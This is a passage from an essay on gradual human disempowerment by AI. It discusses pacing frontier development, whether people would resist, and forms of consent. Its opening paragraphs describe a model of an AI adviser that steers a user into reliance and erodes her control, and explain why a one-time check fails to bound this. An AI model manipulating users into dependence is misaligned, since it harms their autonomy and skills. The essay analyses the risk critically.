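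She could have ignored any of these messages. Oberman shows that checking the adviser once, before people start using it, can't limit how much control they will later lose, because the conversation changes what the check measured. A fixed cap on influence limits the loss in what a person can still secure for herself. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to make her rely on it. Neither safeguard undoes what the adviser has already steered her into, and a memory wipe doesn't restore skills she has lost.

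Oberman calls the equation for reliance a deliberate caricature. It leaves out the many people who learn from advice and then make their own plans. The assumption that reliance raises approval fits the thumbs-up ratings in Sharma and colleagues' data, but that comparison is between different conversations, so it doesn't show that one user's ratings rise as she comes to depend on the adviser. The model is therefore good evidence that harmless-looking messages can add up, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

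### A delay of six weeks

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI progress.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. In November, he described steps that Anthropic was taking on its own in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One was to delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei called this a very substantial delay in a race where the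 leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Lifland (2026) gives this median estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and adds that it is probably slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic gives up at least 42 days of pretraining to postpone these capabilities by only a few days. The estimate leaves out the delay's main purpose, which Amodei says was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model. Six weeks might help considerably with that work.

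Other measures may cause more delay relative to their length. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop better ones, and Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, expects that if Anthropic keeps to the 14-day wait for every new model, it will delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its result isn't independent confirmation.

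Amodei thinks that a company can do more than hold out alone, because adopting responsible practices can start a "race to the top" in which rivals copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. If this works as described, one firm's restraint gives its rivals a reason to copy it, whereas the tenth firm in the inspection example could only watch the others save money. The evidence is Amodei's own account as chief executive of Anthropic, which benefits from the story. Amodei also accepts that competition drives a race to the bottom, and wants legislation.

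Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits. Lifland's group would instead pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the negotiations failed. Neither plan would by itself stop an insurer from replacing its staff with a model already on sale. Zvi expects preventing such replacement to be much harder, because nearly every firm and government that uses AI would have to hold back, not just the few companies that develop it.

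### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe almost unopposed. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that worsen the loss of influence, but hardly any that would slow it. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening, argue about what it means and organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. The people whose jobs AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the weavers were.

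Countries may also take different paths. Jedlička thinks the European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, might absorb job losses better than the United States, while the Chinese government could control companies' use of AI much more tightly. People might even react so strongly to the prospect of powerful AI that they redirect its development before it arrives. Jedlička calls this a social singularity.

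This is a strong objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the expected future. It also undermines the idea that everyone would consent at each step. If thousands of people are striking against automation, they oppose at least some of the steps.

Jedlička's argument doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that governments may emerge stronger after suppressing a revolt, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that this need will shrink. They also expect AI to help governments predict and prevent unrest. So resistance matters most early on, when wages may be rising and people have the least reason to resist.

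The economist Tyler Cowen raised other doubts. According to Zvi, Cowen assumes that people will own and therefore control every AI system, and that the danger must come from AI systems working together. Zvi replies that many owners will let their systems act independently because that is more efficient, and that the argument doesn't depend on the systems cooperating. Ownership might also protect only those who own a lot, and perhaps not even them. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who had most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

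Zvi argues that ordinary people already have little effective influence, which is more awkward for the first of the six claims. If so, they have less to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. But even governments that ignore public opinion have needed their subjects alive and working, and people could also lose the protection that comes from being needed.

### Trying each form of consent

People in this scenario consented to separate steps. The insurer's staff took the money, the woman asked for help with her message, and voters approved the payments. None of them agreed to a general loss of human influence, and none could have given up anyone else's share of that influence.

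A government could instead ask people about the outcome, but their answer would depend on how the government described it. Almost everyone would refuse to become unable to feed themselves, while many might accept ten times their present income in return for less influence. If every living adult knowingly made that trade, their consent would be far better than any the travellers of Ithaca gave. It still wouldn't bind their children, and the adults might be unable to withdraw it, because they would have too little influence left to reverse the trade. The 2025 statement on superintelligence at least calls for public support beforehand, but it wouldn't cover a long series of steps that people take with less capable systems.

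People could also agree on rules now, as Buchanan and Tullock suggest, while many of them don't know whether they will live on wages, investments or payments from the state. The owners of AI companies already have a good idea of where their income will come from, so unanimous agreement is unlikely and will become even less likely. Kulveit and colleagues list some possible rules, such as human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs, the more people gain by getting round it. If only some countries adopted such rules, the countries whose people had the least influence might end up with the strongest economies. An assurance contract between countries wouldn't prevent this, because a country that stayed out could still profit from the others' restraint.

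Asking people for their consent again every few years helps only while they can still say no. A hospital that has relied on AI for twenty years may have no doctors who can diagnose patients without it. To keep the option of refusing open, a society could pay some people to practise skills that machines have taken over. This would look more wasteful every year, and students would need a reason to learn the skills.

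Hypothetical consent is hard to apply here because AI may change what people want. A woman today might refuse to live in a society that AI runs, while her granddaughter, who has had AI tutors and companions since childhood, might accept it. Enoch's concern with people's deepest commitments would protect the grandmother if self-government is central to her life, but perhaps not the granddaughter. As with the railway, predicting what people alive now would say does not replace asking them. Estlund's view could justify overriding a company's refusal to accept a limit, if the refusal was wrong.

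Under Scanlon's test, anyone could reasonably reject a principle that let everyone automate anything, whatever the total effect, because it could leave people unable to survive. Relative disempowerment is a closer case because there are strong objections both to strict limits on the use of AI, from someone who will die unless it speeds up the search for a cure, and to having no limits, from someone who would lose all power to remove a bad government.

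A principle that distinguishes between uses of AI could answer much of both objections. Using AI to search for medicines takes little influence away from citizens, whereas replacing soldiers who might refuse an order removes one of the last checks on a government. A general who wants the machines only because they are cheaper has a weak objection to a rule that keeps human soldiers. The objection is much stronger if a hostile neighbour has already replaced its soldiers, so the rule would have to bind both countries.
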